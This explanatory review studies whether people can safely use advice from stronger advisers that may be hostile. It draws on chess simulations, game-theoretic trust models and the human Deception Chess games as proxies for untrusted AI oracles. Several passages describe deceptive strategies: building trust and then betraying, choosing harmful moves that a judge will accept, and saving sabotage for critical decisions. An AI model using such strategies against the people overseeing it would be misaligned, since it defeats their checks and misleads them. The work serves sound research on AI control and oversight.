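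Some evidence supports the picture of rare decisive errors. Barthelemy (2023), in *Statistical analysis of chess games*, measured the gap between Stockfish's best and second-best moves in about 100 games from a world championship in fast chess and 100 games between top engines, leaving out exchanges of pieces. The gap was typically around 10 centipawns but sometimes reached 1,000. Its distribution followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.8, so gaps above 100 centipawns are roughly a sixth as common as gaps above 10. Under a bell curve, such large gaps would almost never occur. However, a large gap only shows that choosing well matters at that moment. The right move may be obvious, so the finding doesn't show how often players or advisers go wrong at these points.

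### How much one or two moves can change

In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) simulated cheats who consult an engine only once or twice per game. Two copies of Stockfish set to a rating of 1500 played each other, and a third copy at the highest rating setting, 3190, could replace a few of White's moves. Without help, White scored an average of 0.515 points per game. The table shows White's average score with help, over a million games for each result.

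| Moves replaced per game, at most | At random moments | When the gain exceeds a threshold | When waiting promises no more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |

Under the threshold method, the helper steps in if its move improves White's expected score by at least a fixed amount, 0.205 when only one move is allowed. The better method also estimates how much the helper could gain by saving its move for later, and measures every gain by its effect on the final result. By the Elo formula, one move chosen this way adds about 140 rating points, and two add about 255. A single strong move at a random moment adds nothing, presumably because the weaker engine's own move is usually about as good. People rated 1500 waste more of their advantages than Stockfish does at that rating, so Keren estimates that one move would raise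 a human player's score to about 0.63.

The simulation tested only help, so we can only infer whether one or two bad moves could do comparable harm. Harm should be easier in one respect, because a helper has to wait until the player is about to make a mistake, whereas a saboteur can find a losing move in almost any position. For instance, a player who takes the queen in Légal's trap loses the game with that one move.

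But in the simulation White played every move the helper supplied, whereas a judge can reject moves, so a saboteur has to find ones that are bad enough to matter but still look acceptable. The opponent must also punish the mistake, and an opponent rated 1500 may miss the same errors as a judge rated 1500. In Keren's data, human players of that strength who reached a position worth 0.75 points at move 30 scored only 0.64 on average. Comparable harm therefore seems plausible against a strong opponent but less certain against a weak one. The same simulation could test this if the helper tried to make White lose, using only moves a player rated 1500 might accept.

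If the inference is right, a judge can have a high detection rate and still miss much of the harm. Suppose an adviser makes ten bad recommendations, nine that lose 12 percentage points each and one that loses 60. A judge who catches only the nine has a detection rate of 90 percent but prevents 64 percent of the harm.

### Good for whom?

An engine labels a move good or bad by assuming strong play afterwards, but the judge may not be able to play that well. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, trained a neural network on 256 million Lichess positions to predict the moves and results of players at a given rating. They compared Stockfish's best move with the move predicted to give the best result if a player of that rating continued the game. In simulations from random positions, players rated 800 won over 2 percent more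 often with the second move than with Stockfish's, but players rated 2400 won only about 0.3 percent more often.

They also had 20 people play 600 games from positions where the network predicted a difference of at least 20 percent. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the move chosen for their level than after Stockfish's choice, and the weakest did better by more than 35 percentage points. Players at the highest level did equally well after either move. A weak judge who rejects Stockfish's choice in such a position may be acting sensibly, but the test would count the rejection as a false alarm.

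These positions were hand-picked, and the small differences in the random sample suggest the problem rarely turns good advice into bad. Still, an experiment with weak players could score each recommendation twice, once with Stockfish and once with a model of players at the judge's level, and set aside the cases where the labels conflict.

### Why positions must be equally difficult

In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) examined what leads chess players to make mistakes. They used positions with at most six pieces, all of which are covered by endgame tables, and left out positions that were already lost. Their data included 24.6 million decisions by amateurs in online games with three minutes per player, and 880,000 by top players in international tournaments. They counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the result given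 in the table.

Their main measure of difficulty is the blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 18 of 20 legal moves throw away the win, it is 0.9. A simple model fits the data quite well: players are c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, with c about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. For a blunder potential of b, the chance of a blunder is then

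b / (c − (c − 1)b).

At a blunder potential of 0.5, the model predicts that amateurs blunder about 6 percent of the time and top players 1 percent. At 0.9, it predicts about 38 and 8 percent. It therefore predicts that top players blunder more often in dangerous positions than amateurs do in moderately safe ones. The actual games show the same pattern. Amateurs rated 1200 blundered less often than amateurs rated 1800 who faced positions with a blunder potential 0.2 higher, even though the higher-rated player almost always wins when the gap is 600 points.

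Anderson and colleagues then trained a program to predict blunders in a set of decisions, half of which were blunders, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Blunder potential alone gave 73 percent accuracy, the two players' ratings 55 percent and the time left on the clock 53 percent. The full set of difficulty measures gave 75 percent, and adding ratings and time did not improve on that. When the researchers compared players in exactly the same position, ratings predicted blunders with 62 percent accuracy, so skill still mattered. But in a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

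The study mostly concerns players choosing their own moves in fast games with few pieces, which is a different task from judging someone else's recommendation. In the part that comes closer to judging advice, about 720 visitors to chess forums saw pairs of positions and had to say in which one White had blundered. They were right 69 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the program, which relied almost entirely on blunder potential.

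If difficulty has a similar influence on judges, it can easily distort a test of advice. Suppose an experimenter collects the natural mistakes of two advisers, one rated 1800 and the other 2200. The stronger adviser avoids the easy mistakes, so its mistakes will tend to occur in harder positions. Judges would probably catch fewer of them, and the experimenter might mistakenly attribute this to the adviser's persuasiveness or the skill gap itself. The same problem arises when comparing an honest adviser with a deceiver who waits for a complicated position before giving bad advice.

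The best remedy is to use the same positions for good and bad advice and decide at random which judges receive each. When that is impossible, the experimenter can match positions by blunder potential, the depth of the refutation and the time on the clock. Players who receive no advice provide another check, because the share of them who choose a bad move measures how tempting that move is on its own.

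## Theory of an adviser who may want the player to lose

A player who suspects that the adviser wants them to lose has to decide how much of the advice to use, if any. Miller and colleagues designed their proposal around this decision. They had in mind people who must use a powerful oracle, an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions, without knowing its aims. In their game, hostile advisers are common enough that always ignoring the advice works better than always following it, so the player can gain only by choosing which advice to take.

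### Training the two advisers

The plan calls for four programs: a judge, an opponent, a friendly adviser and a hostile one. All would learn by playing, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess from the rules alone. The judge would get one of the two advisers, chosen at random, for the whole game. Before each move, the adviser would send a message, which could be one move, several moves, or moves with reasons. The advisers would play better than the judge because they would have more computing power. Over millions of games, the hostile adviser would learn to mislead a suspicious judge, the friendly adviser would learn to help it, and the judge would learn when to listen.

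The judge and the opponent should be equally strong without advice, so that any difference in their results comes from the advice. The experimenter would have to let the two play each other without advisers and adjust their computing power until they scored equally. Using copies of one program would not be enough, because the judge's own chess would change as it learned to deal with advisers.

The opponent trains separately and never learns that the advisers exist. If it knew, it could prepare for advised players, and the advisers would have to allow for that. Miller and colleagues also wanted the game to resemble the likely first uses of a powerful oracle, such as answering questions about the natural world, which does not change in response to someone having an oracle. The judge commits to a move before hearing the advice, so the experimenter can see whether the judge has learned to ignore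 the adviser altogether.

The rest of this section is mostly theory, because nobody appears to have published a trained pair of such advisers. People acted as the advisers in *Deception Chess*, a series of online games, and Le Mercier and colleagues told a language model to argue for weak moves.

### When to ignore all advice

Miller and colleagues mainly wanted to find the threshold probability of a friendly adviser below which the judge's best policy is to ignore all advice. A threshold of 40 percent would be worse than one of 20 percent, because people would need more trustworthy oracles before they could use them at all. Miller and colleagues wrote in a 2021 version of the paper that the oracle approach would be less likely to work if the judge could make no reasonable use of the advisers.

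Suppose one of N doors hides a prize. The adviser knows which one, but the judge has no idea and may open only one door. A friendly adviser names the right door, and a hostile one names an empty door. If the adviser is friendly with probability p, following the advice wins with probability p, and guessing wins with probability 1/N. The judge should therefore follow the advice when p is above the threshold of 1/N. With ten doors, this means following even an adviser who is hostile 85 percent of the time, because following wins 15 percent of games and guessing wins 10 percent.

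When p is below 1/N, a hostile adviser has to name the right door occasionally, because otherwise the judge could improve their odds by avoiding the named door. With ten doors and p at 5 percent, the adviser has to do this about one time in 19. The named door is then as likely as any other to hide the prize, so the advice is useless.

The threshold is so low because a judge who follows bad advice loses only a one-in-N chance of a lucky guess. Bad advice in chess can cost much more. Suppose a friendly adviser's move raises the winning chance by g percentage points compared with the judge's own move, and a hostile adviser's move lowers it by h. Following blindly pays only if

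p > h / (g + h).

With a gain of 10 points and a loss of 40, p has to exceed 80 percent. A judge who can check advice needs less trust. If the judge rejects a share d of the bad advice and a share f of the good, and plays its own move after each rejection, the threshold becomes

p > h(1 − d) / (h(1 − d) + g(1 − f)).

A judge with a detection rate of 75 percent and a false alarm rate of 17 percent should use the advice if p is above about 55 percent. If the judge caught 95 percent of the bad advice with the same false alarm rate, the threshold would fall to about 19 percent. The formula treats all hostile advice as equally harmful and equally easy to catch, but a capable hostile adviser would look for harmful moves that are hard to catch.

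The threshold can also be low for the uninteresting reason that the player is already likely to lose. If a player has a 2 percent chance of winning and friendly advice would raise it to 30 percent, following advice blindly improves the player's chances whenever p exceeds 7 percent, even if the judge cannot check anything. Miller and colleagues suggest tracking the judge's own estimate of its winning chances so that the experimenter can recognise such cases. They also suggest a version of Go in which the player tries to maximise the final margin, because the result can then nearly always get worse.

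*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) derives thresholds for a much wider class of decisions. The adviser reports truthfully with a known probability and can otherwise say anything. The judge chooses the policy that does best when an untruthful adviser does as much harm as it can. If the probability of truthfulness is below a threshold, a hostile adviser can make the advice worthless. When the world can be in N states, this threshold lies between 1/N and 1/2, depending on what the adviser knows.

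A hostile adviser needs more lies to make advice useless when there are more possible states, such as doors that could hide a prize. With two doors, one lie cancels one truth, because the judge learns nothing if the adviser names the left door as often when the prize is on the right as when it is on the left. With ten doors, the adviser has to name the first door as often when the prize is behind each of the other nine as when it is behind the first. That takes nine lies for every truth, so the advice is useful as long as more than one adviser in ten is honest. But Dworczak and Smolin show that if the judge can only accept or reject a proposal and has no information of its own, advice never helps when the adviser is honest less than half the time.

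A judge should not always take even a mostly honest adviser at its word. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the best policy is to accept reports within a "trust region" and treat any report outside it as the nearest edge of the region. Suppose the judge has to estimate the probability that a position is won and is penalized by the square of the error. If honest reports would be spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent and the adviser is honest with probability 0.9, their equations give a trust region from about 24 to 76 percent, so the judge should treat a report of 99 percent as 76 percent. Reacting more strongly to confident reports would let a hostile adviser do more harm.

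The judge in this model may have private information that the adviser cannot see or tailor its lies to. This leaves out an important feature of chess, which is that both see the same board. A hostile adviser that understands the judge can choose positions that the judge misreads, and the judge's knowledge could then work against it.

### How a friendly adviser can prove itself

A friendly adviser gains nothing by saying it is friendly, since a hostile adviser would say the same. To be trusted, it has to do something a hostile adviser would be unwilling to copy. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the judge must open two doors in turn, and the adviser recommends a door each time.

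Suppose there are ten doors, with a prize of 10 behind one, a prize of 3 behind another and nothing behind the rest. A friendly adviser first names the door with the 10. If the judge finds the 10, it trusts the second recommendation and also gets the 3. If it finds anything else, it ignores the adviser and opens one of the other nine doors at random.

A hostile adviser could earn the same trust by naming the large prize first, but it would then have given the judge 10 in order to withhold 3. It does better by naming an empty door, after which the judge's random guess is worth an average of 13/9, or about 1.4. Each kind of adviser therefore behaves differently, and the judge learns which one it has. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone.)

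The judge has to take a risk on the first door to get this proof. If the adviser is friendly with probability 0.3, following the first recommendation gives an average total of 0.3 × 13 + 0.7 × 1.4, or about 4.9. Choosing two doors at random would give an average of 2.6.

Now suppose one of the empty doors hides a trap worth −100, which goes off only if the judge opens that door second. The table gives the judge's average total under two strategies a hostile adviser could use.

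| First door named by the hostile adviser | Judge's response | Total without trap | Total with trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty door | Ignores the second recommendation | 1.4 | −9.7 |
| Large prize | Trusts the second recommendation | 10 | −90 |

A hostile adviser prefers the first row when there is no trap and the second row when there is one, because giving the player 10 then lets it cause a loss of 100. It will copy anything a friendly adviser does to win trust for the second door, so finding the large prize no longer proves that the adviser is friendly.

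In a pooling equilibrium, both kinds of adviser behave alike, so the judge learns nothing about which kind it has. This happens here when the judge is confident from the start that the adviser is friendly. After finding the 10, a judge who opens one of the remaining nine doors at random expects to lose about 10.8. Following the advice is better only if the probability that the adviser is friendly is above about 87 percent. At 90 percent, the judge follows the second recommendation and expects to lose 7.3. When friendly advisers are less common, a hostile one imitates them only some of the time, but often enough that finding the large prize doesn't prove the adviser is friendly.

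Miller and colleagues conclude that no separating equilibrium exists in the game with the trap. This is right if the judge cannot tell a trap opened first from an empty door. If the judge can tell, a friendly adviser can prove it is friendly by sending the judge to the trap first, when it does no harm, and then to the large prize. A hostile adviser would not copy this, because it would lose its only means of causing a large loss. More generally, an adviser can prove it is friendly whenever it can visibly give up more than a hostile adviser could gain from being trusted.

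Chess seems closer to the game with the trap. A hostile adviser gives up little by advising well for thirty moves if one later blunder can still lose the player the game. Miller and colleagues point out that this strategy can fail if the good advice gives the player a big enough advantage to win without further help. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) modelled advisers with unknown motives who build a reputation by being reliable, and described when they benefit from using that reputation to deceive.

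A hostile adviser might save its bad advice for the decision that matters most. A judge might prevent this by hiding which decisions matter. Dworczak and Smolin describe a 2024 model by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen in which an AI system cannot remember earlier tasks or tell a real task from a test. A hostile adviser in that situation cannot time its bad advice in this way.

The judge can also limit the damage in advance. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) consider an AI system that selects patients for a treatment that helps four in nine and harms the others. Each patient helped counts as +1 and each patient harmed as −1. If the system may use any information and must treat four ninths of the patients, the average result across all patients ranges from +4/9, when the system and the facts are as favourable as possible, to −4/9, when both are as unfavourable as possible. Someone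 who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8 would value this at −1/9 and refuse to use the system.

Suppose instead that the system treats only one sixth of the patients and never has enough information to pick out a group in which fewer than a third would benefit. The best result falls to +1/6, but the worst is −1/18. With the same weights, the value is +1/36, so using the system is worthwhile. Fudenberg and Liang show that without limits on information, every possible gain comes with an equal possible loss, and relying on the system is worthwhile only if the worst case has a weight below one half. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that handing over every decision requires nearly perfect alignment, but handing over particular kinds of decisions can be rational even with moderate misalignment.

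### Why both advisers need to understand people

A hostile adviser that always recommended the worst legal move would fail at once, because the player would stop listening. An ordinary engine can find losing moves, but the adviser also needs a model of how people evaluate positions to pick losing moves that a person would accept.

Bad advice is also risky for the adviser, because if the opponent fails to punish the mistake, the judge may notice what was wrong with the move and stop listening for the rest of the game. The adviser therefore has to predict which refutations the judge will miss but the opponent will find.

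The friendly adviser has a related problem. The best move sometimes looks bizarre to people, especially in endgames that computers have solved, and a suspicious judge may take it for sabotage. Suppose the best move would add 12 percentage points to the winning chance but the judge would accept it only 40 percent of the time, while a plainer move would add 8 and the judge would accept it 90 percent of the time. The plainer move is worth more on average, 7.2 points against 4.8. Uncertainty about the adviser's motives thus makes even friendly advice worse, apart from any harm a hostile adviser does. (Advice may also need fitting to the player's own skill when nobody doubts the adviser's motives.)

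Miller and colleagues would first train the advisers with a program as the judge, because learning takes millions of games, and later replace the program with people. The games with people matter because an adviser trained only with a program might learn to exploit errors that people don't make. It would then seem less dangerous to people than it could become after practising with them.

### Other tasks, and what could go wrong

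The same two advisers could work on problems with no opponent. In one proposed task, the judge chooses the inputs of a mathematical function and receives the output as its payoff. If the judge can easily calculate the output, a hostile adviser can only waste a little of its time. If the judge can calculate it for only some inputs, a friendly adviser would probably look for the best of those inputs.

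In the most interesting version, the judge has only a rough estimate of the output. The adviser chose the input for a purpose, so it is probably much better or much worse than it looks. The judge therefore has to weigh the estimate against the chance that the adviser is hostile, even if the input would seem worth trying if it had come up at random.

In another task, the judge designs the cheapest bridge that can survive a given load in a physics simulation. A hostile adviser proposes changes that look like improvements but introduce a hidden flaw. This task resembles reviewing a real plan more than a chess game does, and the simulation still provides the right answer.

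It is also dangerous, because a bridge design with a well-hidden flaw could mislead real engineers, whether someone used it maliciously or merely mislabelled it. An adviser rewarded for passing off deadly viruses as beneficial organisms would in effect be searching for disguised biological weapons. Miller and colleagues suggest that experimenters might sometimes have to erase a hostile adviser's strategies before anyone sees them. The trained advisers could also be dangerous if someone who would misuse them got hold of them.

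They acknowledge that practice with chess advisers would not prepare anyone for an oracle that could manipulate people into acting against their own interests. They also worry that developers who learn to outwit a chess adviser might conclude they can handle a far more capable system.

To test whether the results generalise, they propose repeating the experiment in many games while varying the players' relative strength, the length of the messages and the probability of a friendly adviser. Chess variants and Go would be easy extensions. Games with chance, hidden information or more than two players would be more informative because they differ more from chess. If the same ways of handling advisers worked in all these games, there would be some reason to expect those methods to work with a powerful oracle. If they worked only under certain conditions, people could plan to use such an oracle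 only under those conditions.

### Choosing among several biased advisers

Miller and colleagues also consider giving the judge a friendly and a hostile adviser at the same time, without saying which is which, and letting them debate. Having both kinds of adviser can help even without a debate. If one of four advisers is friendly and each names one of ten doors, a judge who follows an adviser at random can win one time in four, compared with one time in ten by guessing a door.

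Economists have long studied advisers with opposed interests. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) examines two equally informed advisers who want a decision maker to choose different options and who face a penalty for misreporting. If the penalty is high enough to rule out lying, the decision maker can always choose correctly. But a hostile chess adviser faces no penalty for a lie unless the judge catches it.

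Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026, first version 2025) argue in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competition between advisers can help the user even when no adviser is friendly. Their central condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' aims comes close to the user's own. For example, a doctor might consult several AI systems, each of which aims to help the patient recover but also favours its sponsor's drugs. Because one company's gain is another's loss, these biases cancel out in the average, leaving the doctor's own aim of helping the patient recover.

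To see how the proof works, suppose the advisers are in equilibrium and one of them considers revealing everything it knows. The doctor would then choose the best treatment, whichever adviser had spoken. Because this is an equilibrium, no adviser would gain by speaking, so the weighted average of their payoffs would not rise either. That average is nearly the same as the doctor's own payoff, so the doctor must already be doing almost as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser. If the average differs from the doctor's payoff by at most ε for every action and every state of the world, the doctor loses at most 2ε.

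The proof also assumes that all the advisers have the same information and that any one of them could tell the user enough to identify the best action. Each adviser must commit in advance to a rule for answering questions. The user must know these rules, draw the correct conclusions from the answers and act on them. If the user instead evaluates all the advisers and then picks a single one to consult, Collina and colleagues drop the requirement that one adviser could reveal the best action. They concede that real systems may not reach an equilibrium, which is hard even to compute. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the approach from one user to many.

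To test the central condition, Collina and colleagues gave a language model 100 differently worded instructions for rating 1,000 moral scenarios. They then found the weighted average of these ratings that best matched the model's ratings under a reference instruction. This average had about 52 percent less squared error than the ratings from the best single instruction. In a similar test on film ratings by real people, the reduction was more than 70 percent. An unweighted average did worse on the films than the best single adviser, so the choice of weights matters, although the theorem does not require the user to know them. Most of the simulated advisers were imperfect attempts to share the user's values, and none was hostile.

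Purely hostile advisers do not meet the condition. Let the player's payoff run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. A purely hostile adviser's payoff is 1 minus the player's, and so is any weighted average of such advisers' payoffs. The theorem allows a constant to be added to this average, but even with the best constant, ε is 1. The theorem then guarantees only that the player loses at most 2 in payoff, which is no help when payoffs differ by at most 1. If all the advisers say nothing useful, none of them can gain by starting to help, so the player may do no better than without advice.

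The guarantee can hold even when advisers have mixed motives. Suppose two advisers both want the player to win, but one would also like the opponent's queen captured and the other would like it to survive. If they care equally about the queen, those preferences cancel out and their average aim is that the player wins. The guarantee would fail if they cared only about the queen, because their average aim would then not include the player winning.

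A group with a single friendly adviser also meets the condition, since all the weight can go to that adviser. But Collina and colleagues assume that the user knows the rule each adviser follows and so can tell whose answers are informative. The judge in the chess proposal does not know these rules and has to work them out from the advice.

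## Two chess games with lying human advisers

In 2023, members of the forum LessWrong acted as friendly and hostile chess advisers, roles for which nobody appears to have trained AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had proposed the experiment on Facebook. A chess player takes advice from three experts, two of whom are lying. The aim was to test whether people could "have AI do their alignment homework", that is, let AI systems work out how to keep AI under control, when nobody can be sure that the answers are honest. If the player does better with the advice than without it, people might also get useful work out of AI systems they cannot trust.

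A forum member who posts as Zane turned the idea into a protocol in *Lying to chess players for alignment* (2023) and organised two games. The player won the first and lost the second.

### The rules

The protocol calls for a weak player, an opponent who reliably beats that player, and three advisers who reliably beat the opponent. The opponent is stronger than the player so that a win is evidence that the advice helped, and weaker than the advisers so that good advice is enough to win. Zane preferred chess to games with more luck, such as backgammon or poker, because the protocol needs three clear levels of skill. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had not asked for a stronger opponent and suggested trying a weaker one as well. The player would probably beat a weaker opponent without any advice, so a win would prove little but a loss would be much more damning.

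Since two of the three advisers are lying, the player cannot rely on the majority. Someone outside the game assigns the roles at random and tells each adviser theirs in private. Neither liar is told who the other is, and they aren't allowed to plan together, because Zane thought that real AI systems might have no contact and probably could not read each other's code. The honest adviser knows that both of the others are lying.

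Advisers may explain their advice but may not use engines. Zane wanted them to give their own reasoning, or a lie presented as such, so that the player has an argument to judge. An adviser who copied an engine's move would often have to guess why it was good. One forum member replied that strong players who consult engines can usually explain the moves, and that engines would make the test more like dealing with a superintelligence because liars could set much deeper traps. Another thought engines would help the honest adviser more, because ordinary engines look for good moves and a liar has to invent the supporting details.

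Zane did not allow advisers to settle an argument by playing the position out, since nobody can try out a real plan in advance. The time limit therefore had to be long enough for discussion but too short for a second game. Zane first considered about four hours a side, or four minutes per move for the advisers to write and another four for the player to decide, but both games had a limit of three hours in total. A commenter suggested using a weak chess program as the opponent, and Zane agreed because each game would then need one fewer person.

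### Game 1: a win, and the wrong adviser trusted

Zane published the report on the first game, *Deception Chess*, on 3 November 2023. The player, Alex, played at roughly an 800 to 900 level on the US Chess Federation's rating scale, and the advisers played at about 1500 to 1600. Zane was the honest adviser, and two forum members, Adam and Aphyer, were the liars. The opponent was Komodo 12, a program rated 1600 on Chess.com, though Zane thought it played at only a 1200 to 1300 level on the federation's scale.

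These gaps were smaller than the protocol required. If a player and his advisers are 700 points apart, even an opponent rated exactly halfway between them would score only about 88 percent against the player and 12 percent against the advisers. If Zane's estimates were right, Alex would have scored between 5 and 15 percent against Komodo on his own.

They played for about two and a half hours in one sitting. Alex had White and posted a screenshot after each move in a group chat, where all three advisers could read and answer each other. The liars began by recommending good moves, which Alex played, and by move 16 he was a pawn ahead.

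White's first big mistake was the pawn advance 17. d6. Adam suggested it, and nobody objected much. Zane had considered two replies by Black that were good for White but missed a third, 17...b6, which attacked White's bishop. According to an engine, White should then have retreated the bishop and given up the pawn. Instead, Zane recommended pushing the pawn again, and Alex did so.

Four moves after the first mistake, the advisers argued about where to put the queen. Zane wanted the active 21. Qd5. Aphyer also believed this was clearly the best move and, as a liar, tried to prevent it. He made up a warning that Black might trap the queen and suggested that Zane was plotting to help Black. Alex played the quieter 21. Qd3 and trusted Aphyer more afterwards, and Aphyer was proud of how well the lie had worked. An engine later showed that Qd3 was the best move and that Black really could have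 trapped the queen after Qd5, so Aphyer had saved Alex from a mistake that might have lost the game.

Near the end, Zane recommended 30. f7, which gives up a pawn to force the exchange of queens and rooks. This would have left White a pawn ahead in a simple endgame that Zane considered won. The others were suspicious of the sacrifice, and Alex moved his queen instead. Komodo replied badly, and a move later Alex pushed the same pawn and won the black queen for a rook, which made the rest of the game easy.

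The table lists the main disputed or mistaken recommendations in *Deception Chess*.

| Move | Who recommended it | Verdict after the game | What Alex did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Bb5 | Adam (liar) | About as good as the move played | Rejected it |
| 17. d6 | Adam (liar) | Mistake | Played it |
| 18. d7 | Zane (honest) | Worse than retreating the bishop | Played it |
| 21. Qd5 | Zane (honest) | Serious mistake | Rejected it |
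| 21. Qd3 | Aphyer (liar) | Best move | Played it |
| 30. f7 | Zane (honest) | Winning, in Zane's opinion | Rejected it |

Two of the three recommendations that the engine rated poorly came from the honest adviser. Alex rejected only one of the three, partly because a liar had warned him against it. The table leaves out moves everyone agreed on, and Zane's summary does not cover the whole discussion, so the table cannot give a detection rate.

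Adam admitted during the last few moves that he was a liar, so Alex had to decide whether Aphyer or Zane was honest. Alex thought there was a 70 percent chance that it was Aphyer. Adam didn't know the other two advisers' roles either, but by the end he was 90 percent sure that Zane was honest.

### What the players of the first game concluded

Alex concentrated on judging the moves rather than testing the advisers, though he noted who had recommended the moves that went badly. He avoided risky positions and took unanimous advice as a strong signal. This was sensible because three advisers who agree must include the honest one, whereas two may both be lying. He found it much easier to judge whether a move improved his position than to find the best move, and he often recognised a recommended move as good when he would not have thought of it himself.

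That impression matters because some plans for controlling AI assume that people can check work they could not have produced. But nearly all the recommendations in the first half of the game were good, so Alex mostly had to choose among sound moves. When the advice was bad, he did worse. He doubted that the result would hold with a larger skill gap, though he thought players could develop better ways of testing advice.

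Aphyer had planned to "be almost entirely honest, build trust, and betray him later". Alex soon trusted him. Once, when Adam and Zane both recommended a move, Aphyer said it was fine but that he might play a different one, and Alex played Aphyer's move without further discussion. Aphyer never got to betray Alex because Komodo collapsed after move 25. He thought another 15 moves would quite likely have been enough to ruin Alex's game. In hindsight he judged that Adam, who had started giving bad advice earlier, had done more damage.

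Adam could not withdraw a bad suggestion. He proposed moving the king to h1, which everyone else thought was a terrible move. An honest adviser would know that the other two were liars and would not let them change his mind, so Adam kept recommending the move until it became a running joke. A reader suggested that he could have repeated that the move was good and then named an acceptable alternative. Adam also suspected that his early recommendation of 7. Bb5 had given him away, although the move was sound.

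After Alex rejected 30. f7, Zane wondered whether an honest adviser should keep quiet about good moves that look suspicious. Recommending a weaker move that Alex would accept might have helped him more than recommending the best one. But an adviser who chooses what to say for its effect is no longer completely honest, and Zane considered this a risky way to help anyone. One reader proposed that the adviser do this openly, by naming the best move, admitting that it looks suspicious, and recommending a safer move in case the player doubts the adviser's honesty.

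Zane saw the win as mildly good news about people's ability to find the truth, but gave several reasons it might not apply to AI. The skill gap was small, the time was short, and the liars had spent much of the game helping. A stronger deceiver would be unlikely to rescue the player by accident, as Aphyer had done. It might also have many more chances to deceive, and only one would need to succeed. Aphyer thought he had played the liar too badly for the game to show much about a superhuman AI.

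### Game 2: a beginner loses the queen

The second player, Max, was new to chess. His three advisers had Chess.com ratings of about 1900. Conor was the honest adviser, and Blake and Henri were the liars. Zane helped explain the rules but gave no advice. The opponent was Komodo 10, which the site rated at 1400, again probably too high. The game lasted a little over two hours.

Max, who played Black, did not know chess notation well. On move 2 he played a bishop move that none of the advisers seems to have recommended, and on move 15 he moved the g-pawn instead of the h-pawn they had suggested. Komodo also played badly, and Black soon won a pawn.

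On move 10 Conor encouraged trading pieces, but the group decided against it. On move 17 he strongly recommended exchanging queens, but Max followed Blake and Henri and moved a knight instead. Zane observed that the advisers could hardly discuss lines longer than one or two moves with Max. They had to argue from general ideas, which made it harder for Conor to justify his advice against that of the other two.

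General principles usually support more than one move. Suppose Conor says that Black should exchange queens because a player who is ahead benefits from a simpler position. A liar can reply that Black has an active queen and should keep attacking. Both principles are reasonable, and a beginner can't tell which matters more in this position. A stronger player would ask for specific moves, such as "if you attack, White replies here, and then you lose the knight", and could check each step. If the player can't follow such a line, the honest adviser loses the one kind of argument that is hard to fake. Before the first game, a forum member worried that strong players' reasons would be too concrete for a weak player to follow. Zane replied that the purpose of the game was to find out whether this was true.

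The final mistake was much simpler. On move 21 Max's knight captured a pawn on c2 with check, which left the black queen unprotected next to White's. After White moved the king, Blake recommended taking the rook on a1 with the knight. Conor insisted this was a horrible blunder. Max took the rook at once, and White took his queen. If Max had exchanged queens first, he could have taken the rook a move later and been far ahead.

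Conor needed only one white reply to prove his point, so the loss of long lines does not explain why Max ignored him here. Zane blamed time pressure. The group felt it was running out of time, and Max was often afraid to think for long. But by Zane's own figures, the game ended with nearly one of the three hours unused, so the fear of running out of time may have done more harm than the limit itself.

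Afterwards Max said he was sure that Blake had been lying. He had not realised there were two liars, but once Zane told him, he correctly named Henri as the second with 90 percent confidence. Max therefore lost despite identifying both liars, whereas Alex had won while trusting one. Max may have worked out Blake's role only after losing the queen, so it is unclear whether he followed advice from someone he already distrusted. Thinking there was only one liar may also have misled him earlier, since it implied that at least one of any two advisers who agreed was honest.

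### Do confusion and haste belong in the experiment?

Zane described the trouble with notation and the shortage of time as confounders, outside factors that make it hard to tell what effect the lies had. A commenter disagreed and called them part of what the experiment should measure, because people who try to use advice from AI systems will also misunderstand the problem, make simple errors and run short of time. Good advisers should anticipate and prevent such errors. If Conor had wanted to stop for a lesson in notation but feared that Max would suspect a trick, or if Max had refused a lesson for that reason, that would have been a useful finding.

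A second commenter accepted this argument for time but not for notation. Most legal chess moves are bad, so someone who keeps playing moves by mistake will lose even if all the advisers are honest. The commenter compared this to giving a hard programming task to a grandmother who has never programmed, and argued that the experiment should require some basic skill because nobody would put her in charge of making advanced AI safe. The first commenter replied that today's experts may be no better prepared for the real problem than the grandmother is for programming, and that the programming task might be an even better test than chess.

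Zane agreed with the second commenter about notation, reasoning that people who oversee an AI may not know which actions will achieve their goal, but they should at least know what the goal is. Zane conceded that the time limit was part of the design and that "confounder" was the wrong word for it, but still expected longer games to be more realistic.

Both sides have a point, but the first wants to measure how well a person does with untrustworthy advisers, confusion included, while the second wants to measure how much of the damage comes from deception. Games that gave the same kind of beginner three honest advisers would answer both questions. If beginners usually lost those games too, confusion would be the main problem, but if they usually won, the liars would be to blame, perhaps because they made the confusion harder to clear up. Zane ran no such games. In Max's game, the two known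 mix-ups over notation came well before the decisive mistake, which he made on a liar's recommendation.

One reader thought that four to six games of 20 or 30 minutes would be more informative than one two-hour game, since the player could save the advisers for critical moments. Zane replied that writing advice, comparing it and asking follow-up questions takes far too long for such fast games.

### How much evidence two games provide

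One win in two games is compatible with a true winning rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent, even if we treat the games as samples from the same experiment. The conditions also differed, since the second game had a weaker player, different advisers, a different opponent and a player who had misunderstood the rules. The larger skill gap may have helped the liars, as Zane suspected, but any of the other differences could explain the result.

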